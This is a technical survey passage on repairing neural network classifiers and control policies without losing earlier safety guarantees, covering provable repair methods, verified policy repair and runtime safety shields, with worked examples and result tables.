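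1. Copy the network. The first copy keeps the old weights and only determines which units are on. In the second copy, which computes the output, each unit is on exactly when its twin in the first copy is on.
2. Divide the region into pieces within which no unit switches, here 0.5 to 1 and 1 to 1.5. The output is linear on each piece, so it stays within the limits if it does so at the corners.
3. For each corner, write the output as a function of the changes to one layer of the second copy. If the weight into the unit that produces −x changes by Δ, the output at 0.5 becomes −0.5 − 0.5Δ and the output at 1 becomes −1 − Δ.
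4. Solve the linear programme for the smallest changes that satisfy the specification at every corner. In this case Δ = −0.2 is enough, with no other change.

The repaired outputs at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 are −0.4, −0.8 and −0.7, so the specification holds at every point between them. If the programme has no solution, then no change to that layer of the second copy can satisfy the specification, a fact that retraining could never establish.

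There is no guarantee outside the repaired region. The method minimises the change to the weights, which is a poor proxy for the change in behaviour. In the example, the repair shifts the output by 0.2x for every positive x. At x = 2 the shift is 0.4, larger than anywhere in the region that needed repair. In *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, Fu and Li (2021) also point out that the repaired network's output can jump where a unit switches, because the two copies no longer give the same value for that unit.

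Sotoudeh and Thakur applied the method to an ACAS Xu network that violated a known safety property. The property concerns a five-dimensional region, but dividing a region into pieces was practical only in two dimensions, so they repaired the network on ten two-dimensional slices of the region, which took 21 seconds. The proof covers every point on those slices but not the rest of the region. They also tested 5,466 points outside the slices where the original network had violated the property, and the repaired network still violated it at 290 of them.

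The repaired network was still correct at another 5,466 points that the original had got right. Ordinary fine-tuning caused errors at 650 of those points and left more errors among the sampled repair points than before.

### Keeping the network's architecture

*Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) describes a repair that produces an ordinary network with the same layers and units as the original. The method adds inequalities to fix which units are on or off, so it doesn't need a second copy of the network. If a unit should be on at a given point, the new weights must keep its input there at zero or above, and if it should be off, below zero. Each programme changes the weights of only one layer, along with the constant terms in that layer and later ones, so that the problem stays linear.

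To repair a whole region, they also need to prevent units from switching on or off between the corners. One of their examples requires an output between 0 and 0.4 for every x from 1.5 to 3. Repairing only the two end points gives outputs of 0.35 and 0.4, but the output at x = 2 is 0.532 because a unit switches on there. Their method first adjusts the layers so that each unit is either on at every corner of the region or off at all of them. This makes the network linear throughout the region, so a final programme only has to enforce the specification at the corners.

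The specification then holds at every point of the region, in any number of dimensions. The number of corners limits the method, since a box with d dimensions has 2ᵈ of them. Repairing boxes with 16 dimensions, or 65,536 corners, took more than three and a half hours. A box over all 784 pixels of a digit image would have far too many corners to repair, but a box over a controller's five inputs has only 32. The method can also fail to find a repair that exists, because the switching pattern it tries to impose may be impossible.

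There is again no guarantee outside the region. The programme keeps the changes in weights and in outputs at the corners small, but the repair's effects elsewhere have to be measured.

### Adding a patch to one linear region

Fu and Li leave the original weights alone and add a small network that corrects the output near the fault. Their method, REASSURE, starts from a faulty input and finds its linear region, the set of inputs for which the same units are on. It then computes two things. One is a linear correction p(x) that brings the output within the specification throughout the region. The other is a support function g(x), which equals 1 inside the region and falls to 0 just outside it. The patch is

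h(x) = ReLU( p(x) + K·g(x) − K ) − ReLU( −p(x) + K·g(x) − K )

where K is at least as large as p can ever be in either direction. Inside the region g is 1, so h equals p. Where g is 0, both terms are zero and the output is exactly what it was.

In Fu and Li's example, the network computes ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) + ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) for inputs between 0 and 1, and its output must lie between 0 and 2. At (0.9, 0.9) the output is 2.6. Throughout the linear region around that point, the output is 3x₁ + x₂ − 1, which ranges from 0 to 3, so subtracting a third of it keeps it within the permitted range. The printed correction, −½x₁ − ½x₂, fixes the corner (1, 1) but lowers the output at (0.2, 0.4) from 0 to −0.3, which is too low. This looks like a slip, since the linear programme in their method requires a correct output at every corner of the region.

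REASSURE is the only one of these methods with a theorem about inputs outside the repair. If the patch falls off steeply enough, every linear region that does not touch the repaired one keeps exactly the same outputs, and a neighbouring region that met the specification still meets it. The guarantee for neighbouring regions covers only the specification used for the repair, so a different property could fail there. Fu and Li also leave open how steep the fall-off must be. For large image networks, they attach the patch at a hidden layer, so the change is no longer guaranteed to be local in the input space.

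Tao and colleagues found cases in which REASSURE returns an incorrect network without warning. For example, it does not detect when two faulty points in one linear region have conflicting requirements. When two adjacent faulty regions have different specifications, the output on their shared boundary may satisfy neither.

Patches also make the network larger. Each repaired region adds 164,851 parameters to a digit classifier that started with 89,610. After 500 repairs, another classifier had grown from 150,210 parameters to 318 million and took a minute to process one image. Small controllers grow much less because their regions have few sides. On HCAS, a simplified relative of ACAS Xu, a patch added an average of 66 parameters to a network of about 3,000.

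### Accuracy lost on other inputs

The table gives the drop in accuracy on ordinary test or validation images after each repair.

| Method | Inputs repaired | Accuracy lost (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Provable Repair (Sotoudeh and Thakur) | 100–752 photographs | 1.1–5.3 |
| Provable Repair | 10–100 lines of images, from a clear digit to a foggy one | 1.3–5.9 |
| Provable Repair | 100 foggy digits, three networks | 2.1–9.6 |
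| Architecture-preserving (Tao and colleagues) | 100 foggy digits, same three networks | 1.3–2.7 |
| Architecture-preserving | 50 photographs, two large networks | 0.7–1.3 |
| REASSURE (Fu and Li) | 100 foggy digits, same three networks | 0 |
| REASSURE, patch at a hidden layer | 10–50 photographs | 0.6–1.8 |

The first row shows a somewhat favorable result, because Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired each of ten layers separately and reported the repair that lost least. Repairing an early layer could cause a much larger loss. The loss also depends on the type of unit. A network with GELU units, a smooth alternative to ReLU, lost 42 points when Tao and colleagues repaired it on 100 foggy digits.

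REASSURE fixed the 100 foggy digits but did not improve accuracy on 9,000 other foggy digits, while the architecture-preserving repair improved it by 19 to 32 points. A change confined to one linear region preserves correct behaviour outside that region, but it also leaves similar faults there uncorrected.

### What happens to properties proved earlier

An engineer can't tell from an average loss of 1% whether a particular safety property still holds. Fu and Li tested this directly on HCAS. They repaired the property that the network should command a strong right turn when another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. They then checked the mirror image, a strong left turn for an aircraft approaching from the right, in 79 linear regions where the original network had been correct.

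REASSURE broke none of the 79 mirror-image regions. Provable Repair broke up to 8% of them when it changed the first layer and up to 66% when it changed the last. The damage did not grow steadily with the size of the repair, so an engineer could hardly have predicted it from that size. Repairing 20 faulty regions through the first layer broke 8% of the mirror-image regions, but repairing all 87 broke none.

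A repair can create new violations of the property it is meant to enforce. Tao and colleagues took an ACAS Xu network to which five safety properties apply, and repaired 24 boxes that contained violations. All five properties then provably held inside the boxes. Outside them, the repair fixed all 169,625 tested points where the original network had violated a property. But it introduced violations at 0.60% of the roughly 284 million points where the original had satisfied the properties. That is about 1.7 million new violations, ten times as many as it had fixed outside the boxes. This ratio is only a rough guide, because the two sets of points may not be equally dense samples. In the same test, Provable Repair introduced violations at 0.45% of the points where the original had satisfied the properties.

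They then extended the repair to every input to which the five properties apply, divided into 27,600 pieces. This took 102 seconds, compared with 56 for the 24 boxes, and the resulting network provably satisfies all five properties everywhere. For a network this small, repairing only the known faults would be hard to justify. However, these are single-step properties, and repairing a policy over whole runs needs other methods.

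After a repair, an engineer can rely on an earlier property only if the solver treated it as a constraint, the repair provably leaves the network's behavior unchanged on the inputs the property covers, or someone has checked the property again. Adding constraints is the most direct option, but each one makes it more likely that no repair exists. Sotoudeh and Thakur found a repair for their ACAS Xu network only in the last layer, even without any earlier properties to preserve.

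REASSURE suits the second option. Its patch is exactly zero for any input that violates at least one of the region's boundary inequalities by 1/γ or more, where γ is the steepness the engineer chose. The engineer can check whether every input covered by the earlier property meets this condition without knowing how steep the theorem requires the patch to be. If every input does, the earlier proof still applies.

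Checking again may take little computation when the margin is large. Raising the braking weight to 0.913 can only increase the score, so the original braking property needs no new calculation. The false-alarm property does need one, because its margin was 0.002 and the repair raised the score by up to 0.009. For larger networks, a verifier can also start from the old proof tree, as IVAN does, if the repair keeps the architecture. The other two methods do not allow this.

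*Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) uses the same technique to repair a proof without changing the policy. The proof is a barrier certificate, a function that separates the states a controller can reach from the unsafe ones. When a new unsafe area appears, the method builds a region around it and refits only the certificate's last layer by linear programming. It imposes the certificate's conditions at grid points, with a margin that covers the states in between.

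### Repairs judged by tests

Many repair methods do not try to prove that correct behaviour survives. In *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (2026), a repair succeeds if a measure of the fault falls below a threshold and accuracy on a clean dataset drops by no more than a set tolerance. With 10,000 images and a tolerance of one percentage point, a repair could break 300 correct answers and still meet the accuracy condition if it fixed 200 others.

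*An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt at the Japanese company Fujitsu to meet a stricter standard, which allowed no regressions. A regression is an image that the network classified correctly before the repair and wrongly after it. The network sorted pictures of cars into seven classes, and the dataset had 10,186 images. The repair tool looks for weights that strongly affect the failed images but have little effect on the successful ones, then searches for better values. Its score rises with fixes and falls with regressions, and in one setting a single regression reduces the score to zero.

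They tried 66 combinations of settings, with ten runs each. For partly hidden cars, they kept overall accuracy from falling but could not prevent individual regressions. For front and rear views, they prevented both, though accuracy improved only slightly. It improved even less when they simulated a change in the kinds of images arriving after deployment. When they required no regressions in either the training or the test data, the tool repaired very few images, sometimes one or none. In some cases it had barely changed the weights.

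Counterintuitively, doubling the number of successful images used in the search, from 500 to 1,000, led to more regressions. Nakagawa and colleagues think this is because each regression then had a smaller effect on the score.

All of this evidence comes from tests, which show that certain images kept their correct labels. Nakagawa and colleagues say that preventing regressions on unknown data is inherently difficult. They also searched by hand for settings that avoided regressions and reported the cases with the fewest regressions on the test data, so there might well be more on new images.

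### Rounding a repaired network

A solver usually returns weights with many digits, which an engineer may then round to fit a chip. In the braking example, the weights 0.915 and 0.091 satisfied both requirements. If the chip stores two decimal places, the second weight becomes 0.09 and the first becomes either 0.91 or 0.92. Neither version is a valid repair, because with 0.91 the car fails to brake at x = 0.8 and z = 0.2, and with 0.92 it wrongly brakes at x = 0.72 and full speed. The weights 0.92 and 0.08 do satisfy both requirements, and a direct search over two-decimal weights would have found them.

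Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, gives a theoretical account of this difference. Wurm studies the problem of deciding whether changing at most k weights can make the network meet a specification for every permitted input. If the new weights must come from a finite grid, the problem is in Σ₂ᴾ, a complexity class one level above NP. Problems in this class involve deciding whether some choice works against every possible challenge, which here means whether some set of weights works for every input. With continuous weights, Wurm places the problem in ∃∀ℝ, which has the same "there is" and "for every" pattern but allows polynomial equations over the real numbers. The polynomials appear because the unknown weights of one layer multiply values that depend on the unknown weights of earlier layers.

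Wurm concludes that rounding after a repair changes the problem, and that a repair tool should report which version it solves. The braking example supports that advice. But the complexity results are only upper bounds. Wurm conjectures that each version is among the hardest problems in its class but has not proved it, so one version may be no harder than the other.

The linear programmes described above avoid this difficulty by searching only for repairs with a switching pattern fixed in advance. Their running time is polynomial in the number of corners, which can be enormous. Wurm's limit of k changed weights doesn't protect earlier properties either, since a single weight can affect the output almost everywhere.

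### Verifying a network whose weights are uncertain

The exact weights are sometimes unknown even after the repair. Analogue chips store each weight with a small error, and radiation or an attacker can alter a value in memory. An engineer would then want to know whether any combination of weights within the tolerances can produce an unsafe output on a permitted input.

Wurm proves that this question is ∃ℝ-complete, as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. The result holds even for networks without ReLUs, which are easy to verify when the weights are known. Two uncertain weights on consecutive connections contribute their product to the output, and enough of these products can encode any such system. The result also holds when the tolerances shrink as the network grows. For ReLU networks, proving safety for every combination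 of weights is complete for the complementary class, ∀ℝ.

The proof relies on the network using the same weights in two places, as convolutional layers do. Wurm leaves open what happens when the network uses each weight only once and each weight has its own tolerance, or when only one weight is wrong.

Many exact verifiers translate a network with known weights into linear constraints and on-off choices. If the weights are unknown too, the constraints contain products of unknowns, and Wurm shows that no compact translation of the same kind exists unless ∃ℝ equals NP. Looser methods, such as Wei and Liu's check over a range of weights, still work, but they may fail to certify a range that is safe.

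## Repairing a control policy without losing the cases already verified

A repair that corrects single outputs may still leave a controller unsafe, because the action that causes a crash can come many steps before the crash. Kresse and colleagues give the example of a car approaching an obstacle too fast to stop. Making it brake in the last state before the collision doesn't help. The repair has to change an earlier action, and the car then enters states it never reached before, which also need checking.

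A repair can also make previously safe runs unsafe. Suppose a robot must stay between walls at 0 and 10 metres, and its policy moves it 5 metres left from every position between 4 and 6. A run that arrives at 4.5 hits the wall, while one that arrives at 5.5 stops safely at 0.5. If an engineer changes the action to "move 5 metres right", the first run stops safely at 9.5, but the second hits the opposite wall. If these are the only two actions available, neither keeps both runs safe, so the engineer has to change an earlier action to keep one of the runs out of that stretch.

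The conflict arises because the two positions share an action. In a deterministic environment, a run that stays safe forever never passes through a state from which the same policy later crashes, so changing the action in only that state couldn't harm a safe run. But engineers can rarely change a neural network that precisely.

### Guarding verified starting states during the search

Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023), in *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works*, look for new weights that fix as many starting states as possible without losing any that a verifier has already approved. Their method, Incremental Simulated Annealing Repair (ISAR), works as follows:

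1. Divide the permitted starting states into small regions and run a sound verifier on each. ISAR protects the regions that pass.
2. Simulate runs from 100 random starts in every region. A region with at least one failure needs repair. A region that fails verification but shows no failure is undecided, and ISAR neither protects nor repairs it.
3. Pick the failing region that seems easiest to fix and change all the weights slightly at random. Keep the new weights if they improve a score, and sometimes even if they don't, so that the search can escape dead ends.
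4. Reject the new weights if any sampled start in a protected region now fails.
5. When a region has no failures left among its samples, protect it as well and move on to the next.
6. At the end, run the verifier on every region again.

The score depends on the robustness ρ of each run, which measures how comfortably the run meets its specification. For a vehicle that must stay within certain limits, ρ is its distance from the nearest limit at the worst moment, and it is negative if the vehicle crosses one. The search maximises

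average ρ (starts under repair) + λ · average log ρ (protected starts)

where λ sets how much weight the protected starts get. The logarithm falls steeply as ρ approaches zero, so the search avoids weights that bring a protected run close to failure.

Lu and colleagues tested ISAR on an underwater vehicle that must stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipe for 30 seconds, and on Mountain Car, a benchmark in which an underpowered car must climb out of a valley. They also ran the search without any protection.

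| Benchmark and search | Verified regions | Undecided | Failing | Verified regions lost | Failing regions repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underwater vehicle, original | 141 | 963 | 896 | – | – |
| Underwater vehicle, ISAR | 173 | 1,661 | 166 | 0 | 730 (81.4%) |
| Underwater vehicle, unprotected | 132 | 1,702 | 166 | 9 | 730 (81.4%) |
| Mountain Car, original | 366 | 11 | 523 | – | – |
| Mountain Car, ISAR | 469 | 21 | 410 | 0 | 123 (23.5%) |
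| Mountain Car, unprotected | 485 | 52 | 363 | 29 | 189 (36.1%) |

The 81.4% is therefore for the underwater vehicle and the 23.5% for Mountain Car. The abstract of the journal version, *Repairing Neural Network-based Control Policies with Safety Preservation* (Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2025), lists the benchmarks in the opposite order but keeps the percentages in the same order, so it is easy to match them wrongly.

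The lower percentage has stronger evidence. "Repaired" means only that none of the 100 sampled starts fails, and the search used those same samples to choose the weights. On the underwater vehicle, the number of verified regions rose by 32, so at most 32 of the 730 repaired regions have a proof. On Mountain Car, the number of verified regions rose by 103, and nearly all of those must be repaired regions because only 11 regions were undecided at the start.

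The Mountain Car figures also show some damage outside the protected regions. ISAR repaired 123 of the 523 failing regions, which should have left 400, but 410 failed afterwards. It lost no verified region, so the extra ten must have come from the 11 undecided ones. The original controller may have been safe in some of those, even though the verifier could not prove it.

ISAR does not guarantee in advance that verified regions will remain verified. Step 4 relies on samples because verification is too slow to repeat for every candidate. Verifying one Mountain Car region took 33 minutes on average, or about 490 processor-hours for all 900. A protected region could therefore pass every simulation and still fail the final verification. Lu and colleagues did not see this happen, and suggest using more samples or a larger λ if it does.

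### Fine-tuning from the states that lead to failure

König and colleagues use the verifier more directly in VESPA, their method for repairing decision-tree policies. A decision tree divides the state space into boxes and assigns one action to each, so the verifier can follow sets of states forward and record the actions taken. When a set becomes unsafe, VESPA uses this record to trace it back to the states it came from. Training from the unsafe states would be useless, since the failure has already happened there. VESPA then fine-tunes the tree by ordinary reinforcement learning, starting half the training runs from the earlier states and half from the usual starting states, and verifies the result.

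How far back VESPA goes depends on the task. On CartPole, it goes back ten steps. On MountainCarContinuous, where the car must reach the hilltop within 200 steps, VESPA goes back to the start, because early actions largely determine whether the car arrives in time.

On CartPole, the mean number of verified steps over 48 repair runs rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7. The verifier proved no policy safe for the full 200 steps, but it ran out of memory in 40 of the runs, so the true gain may be larger. When König and colleagues ran the same loop with all training runs starting from the usual states, it reached at least 85.2 steps and needed ten rounds to get as far as VESPA had in two.

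None of the original MountainCarContinuous policies was safe from every permitted start. VESPA produced a policy with a full proof in 53 of 60 runs, and the loop without counterexamples did so in 46. Much of the improvement seems to come from repeatedly training, verifying and discarding bad candidates, with the counterexamples adding a smaller but useful amount.

The CartPole repairs lowered the average return, which counts up to 500 steps of balancing, from 496 to 423. König and colleagues suggest that this happened because the training runs ended at step 200. The median was still 492, so a minority of the policies must have become much worse. The specification did not cover balancing after step 200, so nothing in the loop protected the policies' ability to do it.

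### Deciding whether to accept a repaired policy

König and colleagues use verification results to decide whether to accept a repair, with a different rule for each benchmark. Average return would be a poor test, since the verifier could confirm only 27 safe steps for one of the six CartPole policies with near-perfect scores.

On CartPole, a candidate replaces the current policy if the verifier can prove it safe for at least as many steps. Each proof covers all permitted starting states, so a policy proved safe for 70 steps can only be replaced by one proved safe for at least 70 steps from every start. The loop therefore never loses a guarantee it has already established.

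The MountainCarContinuous rule is weaker. VESPA divides the starting positions into 16,384 regions and accepts a candidate if all of them are safe or if a larger share is safe than before. A candidate that gains 500 safe regions and loses 400 would pass. In the 53 successful runs, the final policy is safe from every start, so any such losses were temporary. In the other seven, the final policy might fail from a start where the original provably succeeded, and the overall share doesn't show whether it does.

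In Lu and colleagues' Mountain Car results, the unprotected search ended with 485 verified regions and ISAR with 469, but the unprotected search had lost 29 regions that were already verified. A rule based on the total would still favour the unprotected controller.

A safer rule would accept a candidate only if every previously verified region still passes. VESPA's verifier gives a separate result for each region, so this rule would need no extra verification. The rule might block useful intermediate steps, though, since a policy may have to get worse in a few regions before it becomes safe in all of them. An engineer could allow temporary losses and apply the strict rule only to the policy that is deployed.

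The repair loop in *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis* (Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2021) handles single-step properties and ends when a candidate network provably satisfies all of them and performs above a threshold. Because only the final network is judged, it doesn't matter which guarantees earlier candidates lost, provided that the list of properties is complete. But such a loop may never end. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023) proves that repairing one counterexample after another gives an optimal result if the process stops, and constructs cases in which it never stops.

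### Changing only the affected leaves or cells

A more local change puts fewer earlier successes at risk. *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning*, by Cascioli, Jain and colleagues, repairs policies made of 20 decision trees. Each tree maps a state to one leaf, which holds a value for every action. The policy adds these values across the trees and takes the action with the highest total.

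The method first searches for unsafe runs and finds the faulty decision in each. A decision is faulty if the policy could still have stayed safe, but the chosen action may lead to a state where safety is no longer certain. An optimiser then makes the smallest total change to the leaf values that stops the policy from choosing the faulty action in each state where it made a faulty decision. Only leaves that one of these states reaches can change. If the existing trees cannot tell two conflicting faults apart, the method adds a tree that can.

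The repair guarantees a different action, but not necessarily a safe one. If the new action is also a fault, a later round has to find it. The method keeps a list of every fault found, so later repairs cannot bring an old one back. It keeps no list of correct decisions, and a repair may also change the actions chosen in other states that share the altered leaves, for better or worse.

In the experiments, this sharing mostly helped. On one delivery task, the policy was unsafe from every tested start before the repair and from 1.2% of them afterwards. Correcting the same 11,349 faults without affecting any other state left it unsafe from 95.3%. Six of the 19 repaired policies in the main results passed a full safety verification. However, in one version of a block-stacking task, the share of runs that reached the goal fell from 92% to 37% because the repaired policy got stuck in loops, which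 can still satisfy a safety specification.

The controllers that Kresse and colleagues use allow an even more precise repair, because an engineer can change the action in one cell of the state space without affecting the other cells. Their method, ReachECO, follows the reachable states forward until some of them could become unsafe, then looks for a different action in those states. If none works, it goes back one step and looks for an action that allows two more safe steps. It keeps going back in this way if necessary.

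Repairs for different runs may require different actions in the same cell, as in the robot example. A solver therefore looks for one choice of actions that satisfies all the repairs and stays close to the original policy. If there is none, ReachECO goes further back. After each change, it resumes verification from the earliest step the change could have affected.

Kresse and colleagues prove that the procedure always ends if there are finitely many cells and actions and the solver finds a solution whenever one exists. It returns either a controller that is certified safe from all the starting states or the answer "unknown". If it returns a controller, no starting state that was safe before the repair has become unsafe, at least up to the verified number of steps.

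On an adaptive cruise control task, ReachECO used the set of states from which a collision is unavoidable and changed the action in about 8% of cells, while a loop of verification and fine-tuning changed it in 97%. Both produced certified controllers, but fine-tuning changed far more behaviour that had not been proven unsafe. In a docking task, ReachECO repaired the least safe controller by changing 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total. These systems have few dimensions, and the backward search takes a lot of computation when a repair has to start many steps before the failure.

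*Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* makes a similar local change when a new obstacle appears. If refitting the barrier certificate around the obstacle fails, the method also changes the policy there. Outside that region, the original policy and certificate still apply. Even when both certificates are valid, a run could leave the repaired region in a state that the original certificate does not cover, so the method also checks the certificate values just before and after every possible crossing, in both directions. In tests with five new obstacles, it always found a repair, and the repairs reduced the reward by 16.2% on average.

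### Learning from a safety controller

Some systems pair a learned policy with a safety controller that predicts the next few seconds and takes over when necessary. *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2020) uses these takeovers to train the policy to need fewer of them, because constant switching can make a vehicle's motion jerky and the safety controller may be slow. In the paper's driving simulation, the controller took 0.39 seconds to calculate a response, but the car needed a new command every 0.03 seconds. The learned policy took 0.0003 seconds.

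The simplest repair is to run the two controllers together and train the policy on the resulting safe runs. But this also teaches the policy the safety controller's cautious behavior. Zhou and colleagues therefore add a second stage. It adjusts the recorded runs to match what the original policy would have done as closely as possible while keeping them safe, then trains the policy on the adjusted runs.

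The simple and two-stage repairs were both tested on Mountain Car with a speed limit at the hilltop. The original policy broke the limit and took 83.8 steps on average. The simple repair took 89.3 steps and the two-stage repair 84.9, with no interventions in the test runs.

The driving test shows more clearly what a repair can lose. A car trained on ordinary roads skidded out of its lane on a frictionless patch in a roundabout. After either repair, it could recover without help. When Zhou and colleagues then removed the patch, the car with the simple repair still steered inwards where the patch had been and crossed the inner lane boundary, on a road the original policy had driven correctly. The car with the two-stage repair stayed in its lane.

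Neither version comes with a proof. Training stops when the safety controller does not intervene in a batch of simulated runs, 20 of them for Mountain Car. A policy that needs intervention in one run out of ten would still pass a 20-run batch about 12% of the time. *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (2024) describes a monitor that checks a safety certificate as well as the policy's behaviour, so it can detect a violated certificate condition even when the run has not become unsafe. This gives the repair more to learn from, but it still depends on which runs occur. Unless someone verifies the repaired policy, the safety controller has to stay in place.

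## Wrapping a policy in a shield

An engineer can also plan from the start to run the policy inside a shield, a wrapper that checks every action the policy proposes and replaces those that could make the system unsafe. The engineer then proves that the shield keeps the system safe, instead of proving the policy safe. This proof doesn't refer to the policy, so it still holds after someone prunes, rounds or retrains the network. But it relies on a model of the environment and covers only the safety property. The shielded policy may lose other properties the policy had on its own, such as reliably reaching its goal.

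### Computing the allowed actions

Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual procedure for a Markov decision process:

1. Build a model that contains only what matters for safety, such as the positions of a robot and the hazards around it.
2. For every action in every state, compute the risk. This is the probability of reaching an unsafe state if the system takes that action now and the safest available actions from then on.
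3. Choose a limit and mark every action whose risk is within it as allowed.
4. In use, translate the sensor readings into a state of the model and look up its allowed actions.
5. If the policy proposes an allowed action, execute it. Otherwise execute an allowed one instead, such as braking.

Written out, the risk of action a in state s is

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′, and V(s′) is the lowest probability of reaching an unsafe state from s′ that any policy can achieve. If no action in a state is within the limit, the shield allows only the least risky ones. Some shields give the policy the list of allowed actions before it chooses, which works only if the policy can take such a list as input.

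In one test, a robot crosses slippery tiles next to lava. With a shield set to limits of 0.01 and 0.001, it rarely fell into the lava. Without a shield, it learned to collect a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training. Building the model is usually the hardest part. The software also lists every state explicitly, so it can handle only small environments.

### Why the proof does not depend on the policy

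The safety proof is simplest when the shield allows no risk at all. It needs a set K of states with three properties:

- No state in K is unsafe.
- Every state in K has at least one allowed action.
- After an allowed action, every possible next state is also in K.

*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) defines a safety controller in essentially this way. Suppose the system starts in K. Whenever it is in K, the shield has an allowed action to execute, whatever the policy proposes, and the next state is also in K. By induction, the system never leaves K and so never becomes unsafe.

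In a finite model, an algorithm can find the largest possible K by starting with all states except the unsafe ones. It then repeatedly deletes any state in which every action might lead out of the remaining set, and stops when no such state is left.

For example, a car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs v²/10 metres to stop from a speed of v metres per second. K contains the states in which the obstacle is at least that far away. Braking always keeps the car in K, so an allowed action always exists. At 20 metres per second and 25 metres from the obstacle, the car has not hit the obstacle, but it is outside K because it needs 40 metres to stop. A shield that intervened only in unsafe states would therefore act too late.

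This argument doesn't depend on the policy, which could be random or even chosen by an attacker, so an engineer can replace the policy without repeating the proof. But if someone rounds the shield's table of allowed actions or speeds up its lookup, the new version of the shield needs its own check. The system also has to start in K, and the shield needs a default action for when the policy responds too late or not at all. Developers put safeguards around language models too, but they have no model of the environment from which to compute a set like K.

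### Simulating a backup policy before each action

Computing K in advance becomes impractical when the state has many dimensions, and the positions of obstacles add more. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) replaces this calculation with a simulation at every step. The method needs a backup policy and a set of states in which that policy is known to be safe forever, such as a car at rest. Before executing the learned policy's action, the method simulates it, followed by up to N steps of the backup policy. If the simulated run safely reaches one of the known safe states, the method executes the action. Otherwise, the backup policy acts for one step, and the method tests the learned policy's action again at the next.

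Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second, 65 metres from the obstacle, and makes one decision per second. The policy proposes keeping the same speed. After a second the car would be 45 metres away and could still stop in 40 metres, so the shield allows it. If the policy then proposes the same again, the shield brakes instead, because another second at that speed would leave the car 25 metres away and unable to stop in time. The car stops 5 metres short of the obstacle.

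The proof is again by induction and shows that the system is always in a state from which the backup policy can recover. The shield allows a learned action only if it leads to another such state, and a backup action follows the recovery that the last simulation found. If the simulation takes too long, the shield can safely reject the action.

Bastani builds the backup policy from two parts. A recovery policy tries to bring the robot to a state of rest, and a second controller keeps it there. The recovery policy can be an unverified neural network, because the system checks each recovery in simulation before relying on it. An engineer could therefore replace it between runs. Replacing it during a run would be unsafe, since the new version might not complete a recovery that the old one had completed in simulation.

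Some states of rest are unstable. A motionless upright pole, for example, falls at the slightest touch. In such cases the second controller has to correct small disturbances, and a verifier has to find the region in which the controller always succeeds. Bastani's method finds this region when the equations of motion are polynomials. For other equations it uses polynomial approximations, so the proof no longer strictly applies. The method also assumes that the equations are known and deterministic, and that the robot perceives obstacles accurately.

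### What overriding does to the task

Suppose a robot can cross a narrow bridge or wait. If it crosses, it reaches the goal with probability 0.95 and falls with probability 0.05. The robot's policy always crosses, and a model checker has verified its 0.95 probability of reaching the goal. An engineer then adds a shield that forbids any action whose risk of a fall exceeds 0.01. The robot can no longer cross, so it waits forever, and the probabilities of falling and of reaching the goal both drop to 0.

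The shield satisfies its proven guarantee, but the verified 0.95 applied to the Markov chain that the policy induced on its own, and overriding the policy's actions creates a different chain. A more typical shield overrides a policy only occasionally, but the effects can still add up. Jin and colleagues warn that a shield that intervenes at the last moment can make a robot oscillate at the edge of the safe region, or get stuck and never finish its task. Their method simulates several steps ahead with the shield active to find the safe action that is best for the task. This worked well on small grids, even with short simulations.

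The original guarantee survives in one case, when the shield allows no risk and the verified policy already had no chance of reaching an unsafe state. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) restates an earlier result that a zero-risk shield makes every policy safe and never overrides a policy that was already safe. Adding the shield therefore doesn't change the verified policy's behavior, and everything proved about it still holds. If the policy is later modified, the shield still guarantees safety, but someone has to check again that the policy performs its task. For a small environment, an engineer can treat the policy and shield as one policy and rebuild the chain, as VERINTER does after pruning.

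Retraining the policy with the shield in place can recover some of the lost performance. In another of Pranger and Könighofer's tests, where a robot had to avoid an adversary patrolling a fixed route, the shielded robot soon learned to reach its goal, while the unshielded one did not. But this training may never expose the policy to the consequences of the actions the shield blocks, so removing the shield later could be dangerous.

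### Limiting the risk of a whole run

Many systems cannot avoid all risk, so a zero-risk shield may block most useful actions. A shield can instead allow a little risk per action, but limiting the risk of each action does not limit the risk of the whole run.

An example from Heck and colleagues has three stages. In each of the first two, the policy can choose a risky action, which fails with probability 0.1, or a safe one. The third stage fails with probability 0.1 whatever the policy does. Suppose the limit is 0.2. The first risky action has a risk of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, assuming safe choices afterwards, so the shield allows it. If the system survives, the second risky action also has a risk of 0.19, so the shield allows it too. A policy that takes both fails with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.19 = 0.271. This exceeds the limit because the shield calculates the risk afresh in each state,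 without counting the risk the policy has already taken.

A shield that keeps track of past risk can prevent this, but it has no information about what the policy would have done in situations that did not occur. Suppose a coin toss sends a robot into room A or room B, each room has a safe action and one that always ends in a crash, and the probability of a crash over the whole run must not exceed 0.5. A policy that crashes in only one of the rooms is within the limit, but one that crashes in both is not. When the policy proposes the crashing action in room A, the shield cannot determine whether it would also have done so in room B. If the shield allows the crashing action in both rooms, a policy that always chooses it will crash on every run. If the shield blocks the action in either room, it overrides a policy that was within the limit.

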